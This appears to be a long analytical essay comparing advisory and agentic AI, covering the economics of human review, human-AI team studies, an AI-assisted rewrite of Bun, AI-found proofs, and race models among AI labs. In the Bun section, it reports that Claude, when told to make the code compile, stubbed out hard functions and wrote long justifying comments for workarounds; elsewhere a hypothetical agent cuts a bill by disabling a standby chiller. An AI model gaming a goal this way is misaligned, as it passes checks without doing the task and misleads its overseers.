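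Long repairs also delay every claim behind them. Suppose the time to handle a claim by hand varies by about half an hour around the average, and a claim arrives every 100 minutes on average. Under Bartolucci and Vivo's formula, a claim waits 56 minutes before anybody starts on it if the team works by hand and 92 minutes if it uses the AI, even though the AI saves work on the average claim. When claims arrive every 65 minutes, the manual team is close to overload, and the wait is longer by hand (450 minutes) than with AI (253 minutes). An overworked team therefore has the most to gain from AI drafts, but it also has the strongest reason to skimp on checking them, because every minute of review delays the whole queue.

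### Whether the person improves the result

The rule assumes that a reviewer improves the result on balance. Gwern doubted that this would last, and gave the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players left most of the play to several programs and won by choosing well among their suggestions. By around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game.

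Chess favours the machine in one respect, because everything relevant is on the board and a human player has no outside information like the manager's insurance contract. Gwern's other example is that human error causes most airline accidents and that pilots may not make flying safer on balance. This example is weaker, because accident records include the crashes pilots caused but not the ones they prevented.

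*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured how well people and an AI did alone and together. On average, people and AI together did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

The average hides a split. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI's own. Two tasks from one study, with the same interface and the same AI accuracy, show the pattern:

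| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was wrong in 27% of cases on both tasks. People lowered the error rate to 10% on the bird task, a net reduction of 63%. They raised it to 31% on the hotel review task, so involving them would not have been worthwhile even if it had taken no time or money. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

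These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since nearly all predate the current kind of chatbot. They may also understate how well people can use an AI's advice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers had been right. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases. When people received both the AI's explanations and the correct answers, the person and the AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone, by 0.3 standard deviations, though the estimate is uncertain. When people received explanations but no answers, the pair fell short by 0.31. None of the studies varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between them may explain the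 gap. If feedback does help, the manager has an advantage over most of these participants, because the manager sees the actual bill every month.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a newer trial, from 2024, in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model by itself scored 16 points above the unassisted group, yet access to it improved the physicians' scores little, if at all.

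Later trials found larger benefits. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial with 70 clinicians in which the clinician and the AI assessed a case independently, and the AI then wrote a comparison of their opinions. Clinicians who used their ordinary resources were right 75% of the time. Those who worked with the AI were right 82% of the time if they gave their opinion first and 85% if the AI did. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the teams' scores. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it.

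*Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026) tested an orthopaedic assistant with 81 physicians and the records of 307 patients. Physicians at every level of experience did better with it, and assisted residents outperformed unassisted experts by 7.3%. But the physicians had all seen the same cases without help a month before, so familiarity may account for some of the gain.

These trials show that AI now helps doctors. To decide whether to keep the doctor, a hospital needs to compare doctors using AI with the AI alone. In the trial with 50 physicians and the one with 70 clinicians, the AI alone scored higher than the doctors who used it, although the difference in the second trial was not statistically significant. But tests like these usually start from a case that somebody has already written up. In a clinic, the doctor also has to examine the patient and notice what is missing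 from the notes, and these tests don't measure those skills.

Reviewers may also contribute less over time. Gwern compared them to drivers who follow GPS directions and lose the ability to notice a wrong turn. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects evidence from several fields that long use of automation erodes the skills needed for oversight. A company could slow this loss by having people make some decisions unaided, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests, but those decisions would take longer and cost more.

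### Supervising goals and results

A person can set the goal and the rules, let the AI work, and check the result. This is a middle course between approving every step and leaving the AI alone. Catalini and colleagues call it a "sandwich", with people at the start and end and machines in between.

The best-documented large example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code and has more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. The translation took 11 days and used about $165,000 worth of computing at Anthropic's prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. They might have needed longer, because the old program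 keeps gaining features during a rewrite. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a rewrite planned for nine months can easily take eighteen.

Nobody could have approved this work step by step. The change added just over a million lines, and one reviewer reading 400 lines an hour would need about 2,500 hours to read them. That is more than a year of full-time work, and longer than three engineers would have taken to write the code by hand.

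Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, and had it write up the result as a guide. After a trial on 3 of the 1,448 files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong. The reviewing copies saw only the changes, not the first copy's reasoning.

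For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the output and looked for problems in the process. When something kept going wrong, Sumner changed the instructions and left Claude to fix the code. For example, when asked to get the program to compile, Claude began replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the copies of Claude reviewing the work to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

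The final check was Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks on some platforms. Once every test passed on all six platforms, Sumner confirmed that the tests were running, tried some commands by hand and merged the new code. The code was not yet released, so there was still time to find mistakes.

The translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Rust dropped a line that had run in every Zig build, because it removes certain checks from release builds along with any code inside them, so the release version failed even though the test version worked. However, the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one.

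Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model that did the work. But the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in an installed copy of Claude Code, evidence that the new Bun was already running on a very large number of computers.

Bun was unusually well suited to this kind of supervision because the old program defined what the new one should do, the tests did not depend on the language the program was written in, and failed attempts used up only computing time. The reviewing copies came from the same model as the writer, so they were less independent than two people would be. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI systems checking each other can share blind spots, which is a reason to trust the tests more than the reviews.

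The facilities manager would find it harder. They could tell an agent to cut the bill, keep the servers below a certain temperature and report every month. The agent would switch off the standby chiller, the bill would fall by $14,000, and the monthly report would look excellent. If the manager approved each step, they could object to switching off the chiller even if they had never thought to write a rule against it. To supervise only the results, they would have to put the insurance contract into the rules beforehand, or they would discover the omission only after the main chiller had failed.

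### What keeps the person in place

Gwern accepted that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents, but thought the pressure to adopt them would always be there. How much these obstacles matter depends partly on who bears the consequences of mistakes.

Liability raises the loss in the break-even rule. If a company has to compensate everyone its agent harms, a $10,000 mistake costs it $10,000, and a $5 review is cheap by comparison. The law can also require effective human oversight even where the break-even rule wouldn't justify it, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. A hospital may want a doctor to sign off on a diagnosis even if the AI is more accurate, because the patient then has someone to hold responsible.

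Insurance can weaken this protection. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to sell insured outcomes, with somebody other than the reviewer guaranteeing the result. For the earlier AI with a 1% error rate, insuring an unreviewed action costs about $2 if each mistake costs $200, which is less than the $5 review. If each mistake costs $10,000, a review lowers the premium from about $100 to $50, so the company saves money by keeping the reviewer. Liability therefore keeps people mainly where they demonstrably reduce losses.

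Rare but very large losses can justify review even when it seems to achieve nothing. Suppose one action in a million causes a loss of $50 million, and a reviewer would catch half of these. Each review is then worth $25, five times its $5 cost. But a company that takes 100 actions a day would face such a loss only about once in 27 years. Until then it would spend $182,500 a year on reviews with no visible benefit, while competitors without reviewers had lower costs and equally clean records. Grace thought that overseen AIs might lose out for this reason, even if oversight cost little compared with the catastrophes it prevented. A company worth $10 million also can't lose more than that, so the same review would be worth only $5 to it, no more than the review costs.

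GPT-5's results suggest that serious mistakes were not so rare in 2025. Graders judged about 3% of the GPT-5 work that lost to the human version to be harmful or dangerously wrong, which is at most 1.8% of everything the model produced. Patwardhan and colleagues put the cost of a review at $86. If a reviewer caught half of these failures, that would be enough to justify the review wherever a failure cost more than about $9,400. The published speed and cost comparisons don't include these losses.

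Customers may also want to decide for themselves. Under Amdahl's law, the person's 9 minutes count as a delay, but someone choosing a flat or a medical treatment may not want to be spared the choice. Gwern's remark about Google Maps fits journeys better than decisions about how to live. The American adults who told researchers they wanted to keep the final decision have a preference that companies can make money by serving, though it may weaken as people get used to agents.

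People are still closely involved in many working systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. This may be partly due to liability, customers' wishes and the agents' unreliability. Unreliability will become a weaker reason to keep a person involved as the models improve.

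## Whether systems that act also learn and reason better

The economic argument for agents is that customers would rather pay for results than advice, which could be true even if advisers were just as intelligent as agents. In the second half of *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that acting also makes a system more intelligent. If so, people who use only advisers get worse advice as well as slower results, and Karnofsky was wrong to think that a tool could match an agent at everything except execution.

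### An agent can always just give advice

Gwern's essay offers a "trivial proof" that the best agent is at least as good as the best adviser. An agent can do whatever an adviser can, because it can choose to take no action except communicating. It can therefore match the adviser where acting is no use and do better where acting helps.

This rests on two assumptions that Gwern states. The agent must have enough data to learn where acting doesn't help, and a long enough future to make up for what it loses by trying things out. Suppose the facilities manager's agent already saves $8,000 a month by keeping the server room warmer. It could instead try an unfamiliar setting that has a 20% chance of saving $14,000 a month and otherwise saves nothing. A month's trial costs $8,000 − 0.2 × $14,000 = $5,200 on average. If the setting works, it saves an extra $6,000 in every later month, so the average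 gain from the trial is 0.2 × $6,000 = $1,200 a month. At that rate, the trial takes more than four months to pay for itself. If the company is moving out in three months, the agent shouldn't try the setting. But it can work that out only if it knows the odds, and it also needs trials to learn those.

Current models sometimes use tools when they would do better without them. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tested models on 200 multiple-choice questions that call for a chemistry simulator. In some cases, models did worse with access to the simulator, although they could have ignored it and answered as before.

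Even where both assumptions hold, the proof shows only that agents are at least as intelligent as advisers, and Gwern notes that someone could accept it and still believe the two are equally intelligent. Gwern also concedes that systems that make more of their own decisions are harder to build, can take much more computing to train, and may need more data overall, because they have to learn to make those decisions. But Gwern claims they still end up better, because they can choose what to learn from.

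### Finding a threshold in ten tests

Suppose a cooling system has settings from 0 (coldest) to 1 (warmest), and the servers start to slow down somewhere in between. The manager wants to find that point to within 0.001. Each test shows only whether the servers slow down at one setting.

If the manager tests 1,000 settings at random, the nearest setting on each side of the threshold will be about 0.001 away on average. A guess halfway between those two will be close enough about 86% of the time.

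Choosing each setting based on the last result is much faster. The manager first tests 0.5. If the servers slow down there, the threshold is lower, so the next test is at 0.25. Each test halves the interval that contains the threshold, so ten tests shrink it to 1/1,024 of its original size. Ten times the precision would take ten times as many random tests, but only three or four more halvings. In general, the number of tests needed to reach an error of ε is proportional to 1/ε for random testing and to log(1/ε) for halving.

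Methods in which the learner picks its own examples are called active learning. The gain is rarely this large in practice. One faulty test result makes the halving method discard the half containing the answer, and it never searches there again. For realistic experiments with noisy results, Gwern mentions gains of 50% or more over a naive design.

The hundredfold saving comes from choosing the tests, which an adviser can do by naming a setting and waiting for the manager to report what happened. At one test a day, the manager would finish in ten days instead of almost three years. An agent with access to the controls might finish in an hour, but most of the improvement doesn't depend on that access. The manager could also narrow the gap with the agent a little by running tests at the same time. With ten identical server rooms, each round of tests cuts the interval to an eleventh, so three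 rounds are enough.

### How far the effects can spread

Gwern classifies actions by where they occur: inside a computation, in training, in the selection of data, in the design of the network, or in the environment. For advisory AI, how far an action's effects can spread matters more than its level in this classification. Some choices affect only the system's own calculations. Others affect only a closed environment, such as a game or a sandbox (an isolated computer where programs can run without affecting anything else). Actions in the open world affect people, their property or other people's computers.

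| Source of improvement | What the system decides | Where it acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | Which parts of a text or picture to concentrate on | Inside the computation |
| Longer reasoning | When to stop working and answer | Inside the computation |
| Choice of stored training examples | Which to learn from next | Inside the computation |
| Self-play at Go | Which moves to try | Closed environment |
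| Running code or a simulator | Which programs to run | Closed environment |
| Checking proofs by computer | Which proofs to submit | Closed environment |
| Practising with a real robot arm | Which movements to try | Open world |
| Experiments on customers or patients | Whom to treat, and how | Open world |

An adviser can make any choice inside its own computation. It can also act in a closed environment and still be an adviser, provided the isolation holds, because people receive only information from it. A program that reads a stored copy of web pages is in a closed environment, but one that browses the live web is not, because it can also send messages and fill in forms.

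A system can learn a great deal in a closed environment. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games. It then played against itself and improved from professional level to well beyond any human player. Its play included tactics and positions that appear nowhere in the human games.

A confined oracle could learn by this kind of trial and error. The method suits Karnofsky's goal-free tool less well, because it requires a score to improve, and a network trained by rewarding wins is already goal-directed. Gwern's argument is therefore stronger against advisers without goals than against advisers without access to the world.

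### What reasoning adds and what tools add

Today's reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, and much of this ability comes from reinforcement learning. Typically, a model attempts a problem many times, a program grades the answers, and training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. This only works if some attempts succeed. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has about an 87% chance of at least one success in 200 tries, but a model that solves it once in a million will almost certainly have none to reward. Developers therefore start from a network that has already learned from human text, much as AlphaGo started from human games.

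In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Scientific American reported that only 26 of the 630 contestants did better and that the model had no search engine or mathematical software. While it worked on the problems, it therefore made choices only within its own computation. Alexander Wei of OpenAI, quoted by Willison, attributed the result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and to more computation while the model was answering.

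*ToolGate* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much reasoning and tools each add. It collected scientific questions that call for FEniCSx, a program for simulating physical systems. On 256 questions that two other models had failed, GPT-5.5 solved 49 with its reasoning switched off and 121 with it on. When it could also run FEniCSx, it solved 130 of the remaining 135. That figure is raised by the 68 questions that had already passed a check that an agent with the software could solve them, but GPT-5.5 also solved 62 of the other 67. Because the selection removed questions that a model could answer unaided, these results show how large the gain from a tool can be but give little evidence of how often it arises.

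More reasoning doesn't always make up for a missing tool. Without the chemistry simulator, models in *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* answered between 27% and 42% of the questions correctly. Always picking the most common answer would have scored 31.5%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised three models' scores by 6 to 8 points and lowered two others' by 4.

*JFinBench* (2026) gave 12 models questions from Japanese financial exams, with and without a terminal and web access. Every model did better with the tools, one of them by 29.9 points. But the ranking hardly changed, and the same three models led both times, which suggests that a model needs knowledge of its own to decide what to look up. One agent answered a question it had failed without tools by fetching the laws in force on the exam's reference date from a government website. A stored copy of those laws would have worked just as well,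 but someone would have had to supply it in advance.

A system can also learn by acting and then stop acting. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes models that were trained to run code in a sandbox while solving problems, then tested with text alone. On most of the tests, they reasoned in text at least as well as before. This fits Gwern's view that acting improves a system, but also means a developer could train a system in a sandbox and then offer it only as an adviser.

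### How AI found the proofs of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It shows that if a fluid starts at rest and only a smooth force acts on it, its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. This settled one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how groups of agents running on an unreleased model worked on the problem. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group, while OpenAI kept them isolated and monitored. Some groups tried to prove that the equations never break down, and others that they can. Nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to solve a similar problem about fluids without viscosity. The researchers then moved agents from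 other problems, showed them that solution, and passed useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and reached a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The agents acted only in a closed environment. They sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, and at ten seconds each, a person would have needed 7,500 hours to approve them all. Nobody had to approve them, because a bad message could only waste computing time. People received a written proof and a formal one, the kind of output an adviser produces.

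Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents relied heavily on work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The two had combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down, but their method could leave the force irregular. The agents found a way to keep it smooth.

A rival team used AI more like an adviser. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked with several companies' models, made slow progress for most of a year, and had a computer-checked proof of a related result by 22 August. Comparing the two efforts is a poor test of agents against advisers, because OpenAI had a new and stronger model and, by one of its researchers' estimates, spent several million dollars on computing.

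OpenAI does not report how its agents would have performed without code or stored web pages. Some evidence suggests that mathematical discovery does not require the internet. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Alpöge said that the public Claude Fable model reproduced about half of ten earlier OpenAI results within 24 hours, working autonomously and offline from a generic prompt. Most results also take far less computing than Navier–Stokes did. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied a large release in October, reports an average of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro per result.

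In November Alpöge, working with Claude, produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, which would take one person about 12 years of full-time work to read at ten pages an hour. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the computer check covered more than 175,000 Lean modules and included two independent verifiers. Three months earlier, people could still follow Claude's progress on the subject. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased version improved a known partial result from 41.6% to 67.2% of the cases that the hypothesis covers. Two mathematicians studied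 that proof and condensed it for other experts.

A computer can check a proof that nobody has read, but people still have to make sure that it proves the right thing. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's formal theorem about this particle physics theory was at first slightly too weak to establish what the company had announced. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. In December OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, based on a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the proof checker Lean accepted the proof for one such space, while the papers also claim that there are infinitely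 many.

Mathematics is unusually well suited to closed environments because a proof checker can grade any attempt quickly and with almost no errors. The facilities manager has no comparable way to grade attempts, since a simulator of the building would probably leave out the insurance contract.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler gives a broader reply to the idea that high intelligence needs agents. He pictures advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task such as translation. One service develops new ones. If the manager needed a forecast of energy use and no service could provide it, the development service could train and test a forecasting program and hand it over. Together, the services could do almost anything, although none of them would have to pursue broad goals. Drexler counts agents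 as one class of product that such a collection can supply, but denies that progress depends on them.

Drexler accepts that reinforcement learning is powerful, but he argues that developers can use it to build components for particular jobs, and that a component which learned from rewards need not keep seeking them. He also distinguishes learning from competence. The finished forecasting program can forecast very well without continuing to learn, let alone experimenting on the building. He argues that people can guide and monitor the research from outside its fastest loops, so oversight need not slow it down much. But he warns that systems built with reinforcement learning could still be dangerous, and says researchers need to study how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging among services.

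A 2026 result counts against Drexler's view that developers would do best to build broad abilities by combining narrow ones. OpenAI disproved an old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős using a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. The idea of bounded tasks has held up better. The Navier–Stokes project had a fixed question, an isolated workspace and a definite end, and it used one model to find the proof and another to formalise it. It looked like a service from outside, though thousands of agents worked inside it.

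### Experiments for people to run

Some things can be learned only by acting in the world. Gwern's example is a robot arm that has to learn to grip. A recording of random movements would probably contain no successful grip, so the system has to try a movement, measure how close it came, and try a better one. Records of ordinary activity are incomplete in a different way, because they omit what people don't do. Go programs that learned only from human games can respond badly to moves so poor that no human would play them. Similarly, the manager's meter data contain no month in which the standby chiller was off, so an adviser with only those data can only guess what would happen if it were.

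Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor can propose experiments for people to carry out, so science doesn't need agents trained by reinforcement learning. A standard way to rank experiments is by how much information each should provide. Suppose the main chiller is using too much power, and the cause is equally likely to be a dirty coil or a faulty sensor. The predictor estimates that a hand thermometer's reading would differ from the sensor's 95% of the time if the sensor is faulty and 5% of the time if it isn't. It also estimates that running the chiller at half load overnight would make the problem disappear 60% of the time with a dirty coil and 50% with a faulty sensor. From these probabilities, ordinary code can calculate that the thermometer should provide on average 0.71 of the one bit of information needed to identify the cause, and the night at half load only 0.007. The thermometer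 test is therefore ranked first, and the manager can reject any other test on the list, such as shutting down both chillers.

How much human approval and preparation slow an adviser's learning depends on how long each experiment takes. A clinical trial might last six months, and a day of approval and preparation adds about half a percent to that. If a test takes one second, waiting a minute for approval makes it take 61 times as long. A system can do many quick tests, such as running a program or checking a proof, in a closed environment without approval. Advisers are therefore at the greatest disadvantage when learning depends on rapid feedback from the outside world.

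Gwern gives the example of YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video a viewer would watch with one that used reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called the new system the site's largest improvement in two years from a single launch, and said it could "lead the users toward a different state". Nobody could have approved its recommendations one by one. A predictor trained under Scientist AI's rules could not have learned to make them, because those rules forbid rewarding it for its effect on people.

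## Whether rivals can hold each other to advisory systems

A company that would rather sell only advice may still build an agent because it expects its competitors to build one. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues more generally that markets and armed forces penalise a lack of agency, and that because people want different things, somebody will always choose an agent. The strength of this argument depends on how one firm's best choice changes with another's, and a small game is enough to work that out.

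### Two firms that could both do better

Suppose two firms sell energy-saving systems to companies like the facilities manager's. Each decides whether its system will only give advice or also operate the equipment. The table shows invented figures for one firm's yearly profit, in millions of dollars.

| | Rival keeps to advice | Rival's system acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm keeps to advice | 10 | 4 |
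| Firm's system acts | 12 | 7 |

If the rival keeps its system to advice, a firm raises its profit from 10 to 12 by letting its own system act. If the rival lets its system act, the firm raises its profit from 4 to 7 by doing the same. Each firm therefore earns more by letting its system act, whatever the rival does, and both end up with 7 when they could have had 10. Exchanging promises doesn't help, because a firm that trusts its rival's promise earns 2 more by breaking its own.

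The result changes if acting has a cost. Suppose a firm whose system acts expects to lose 2.5 a year to accidents. Acting alone then earns 9.5, less than a firm earns when both keep to advice, so neither wants to act first. But if its rival acts, a firm earns 4.5 by acting too and 4 by holding back, so once both act, neither wants to stop first. For any expected loss between 2 and 3, it is therefore stable for both firms to keep to advice and also stable for both to act. If the loss is smaller, both act, and if it is larger, both keep to advice.

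Between those limits, each firm's choice depends on what it expects of the other, so the prediction that "rivals will do it anyway" is self-fulfilling. With a loss of 2.5, a firm does better by keeping to advice if it thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to act. With a loss of 2.1, the threshold is 10%, and a rumour about the rival's plans might be enough to start the race.

A regulator can create the cost with a fine. If inspectors detect a breach with probability d and the fine is F, restraint holds when the expected fine, d × F, is at least 2. A fine of 4 is enough if inspectors catch half of all breaches, but if they catch one in ten, it has to be 20, or two years' profit. Ending a race that has already begun takes an expected fine of at least 3, so a regulator that acts early can use a smaller one.

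*To regulate or not* (2019) models a harsher penalty, in which customers stop using the products of any team found to be developing unsafely, so the team earns nothing. In the two-firm game, a 17% chance of this penalty would be enough to preserve restraint, and a 43% chance enough to end a race.

### Whether the firms can police each other

The firms might keep their agreement without a regulator if they face the same choice every year. Suppose each year there is an 80% chance that the market lasts another year, so it lasts five years on average. Each firm limits its system to advice until it discovers that the other has broken the agreement, and from then on both let their systems act.

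A firm that never breaks the agreement expects to earn 5 × 10 = 50. One that breaks it immediately and is discovered after a year expects 12 + 4 × 7 = 40, so cheating earns less even without fines. But the cheating firm expects 49.8 if its rival takes four years to notice and 51.8 if it takes five, so cheating earns more than restraint when discovery is slow enough.

How quickly rivals would find out about an agent depends on where it works. A firm can hardly sell an agent to the public without its competitors hearing about it, but it could use one privately to run its own business or do its own research. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a model of AI competition in which rivals can observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay.

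Retaliation also has to take away what the cheater gained. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies develop AI over an unknown number of rounds. Each round, a company advances 1 step if it develops safely and 1.5 if it does not, and the company ahead at the end wins a prize. If one company cheats once and both then develop unsafely for the rest of the game, the cheater stays half a step ahead and wins, unless the extra risk it has built up causes a setback. Threats of retaliation should therefore work better in a market where customers can switch suppliers every year than in a race where an early lead is permanent.

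Real markets also have more than two firms, and each additional firm could break the agreement. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another race model, acknowledges that its two players are a simplification and that private companies and smaller states may be racing too.

### Losses that fall on other people

So far we have assumed that each firm pays for its own accidents. Under the break-even rule, reviewing a payment to a supplier was worth $50, because a mistake costs $10,000. If the firm bears only a tenth of that loss and its customers or neighbours bear the rest, the review is worth only $5 to the firm. If the review also costs $5, it is no longer clearly worth doing for the firm, although it is still worth $50 to society.

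The same thing happens in the two-firm game. If accidents cost 2.5 a year but the firm pays only a tenth of that, it earns 11.75 by being the only one to deploy agents, compared with 10 from advice, so the race resumes. Total damage would have to reach 20 a year before the firm had a reason to hold back. Making it liable for the whole loss would make mutual restraint stable again without a ban on agents.

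Liability is less useful against a catastrophe that would destroy both the company that caused it and its competitors. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three AI labs in this position. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, but a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. The labs choose how much of their computing to use for making their models more capable, rather than whether the models may act, but the temptation is similar.

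In Gan's main scenario, a lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the accumulated hazard of a catastrophe by about 0.083, which is roughly an 8% chance. If the three labs decided together, they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0025. Most of the gap (0.075) comes from competition for the prize, and 0.005 comes from each lab ignoring the losses it imposes on the other two.

The racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A rule that binds all of them lengthens this to 69 months and lowers the chance to 6%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, the others reduce the share of their computing used for research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction under the common rule.

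These numbers illustrate a scenario and do not estimate real risks. Gan takes the 75% starting risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the competition so that the labs race at the assumed speed. If the starting risk is 25%, the safety gain a racing lab demands for a month's delay falls from 33 times what the labs would demand as a group to about 7 times. The model is more informative about what happens once a race is under way than about how likely or dangerous a race is.

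### How many rivals there are and what they know

In Gan's model, two racing labs would spend 11% of their computing on research, and four would spend the maximum of 95%. An older and simpler model, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, also finds that more competitors usually means less care, and adds a surprising result about information. It works as follows:

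1. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a level of care s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. Care slows a team down, so a less able team can win by taking less of it.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

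A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same care. A team that lowers its care by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is the added risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The two balance at

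s = μ / (en)

or at complete safety if this exceeds 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting corners.

The next table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
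| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing more makes things worse because a leader who can see that a rival is close has to take less care. Suppose the leading team is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1. The second team can overtake by taking 0.3 less care than the leader. Since losing is worth nothing to the second team, it will overtake whenever it would still have any chance of success. The leader can prevent this only by reducing its care to 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. With enmity of 0.5, the second team has less reason to overtake, and the leader can keep its care at 0.6.

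Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

The approval step in advisory AI can be treated as the care that slows a team down. The model then poses a problem for any agreement, because the parties have to monitor each other to detect breaches, and monitoring may also reveal how close their rivals are. But an inspector could confirm that a person approves each action without disclosing how capable the system is. Armstrong and colleagues warn, though, that keeping capabilities secret can undermine the trust an agreement needs.

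Gan finds that extreme openness has the opposite effect. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, all of them would share the same lead and slow to the pace set by the common rule. A lab that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to rush, but that reason disappears once they share every discovery. Gan notes that labs are less open than this in practice, since they publish late and keep some of their work private.

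The 2013 model fits a single race to build a very powerful AI better than it fits a market where many firms sell agents side by side. Enmity may well be high in such a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable, and that racing promotes secrecy. Secrecy makes a breach harder to detect when the temptation to commit one is greatest.

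### Where the law keeps a person in the decision

The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. The article generally allows the system to act. It comes closest to forbidding this for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

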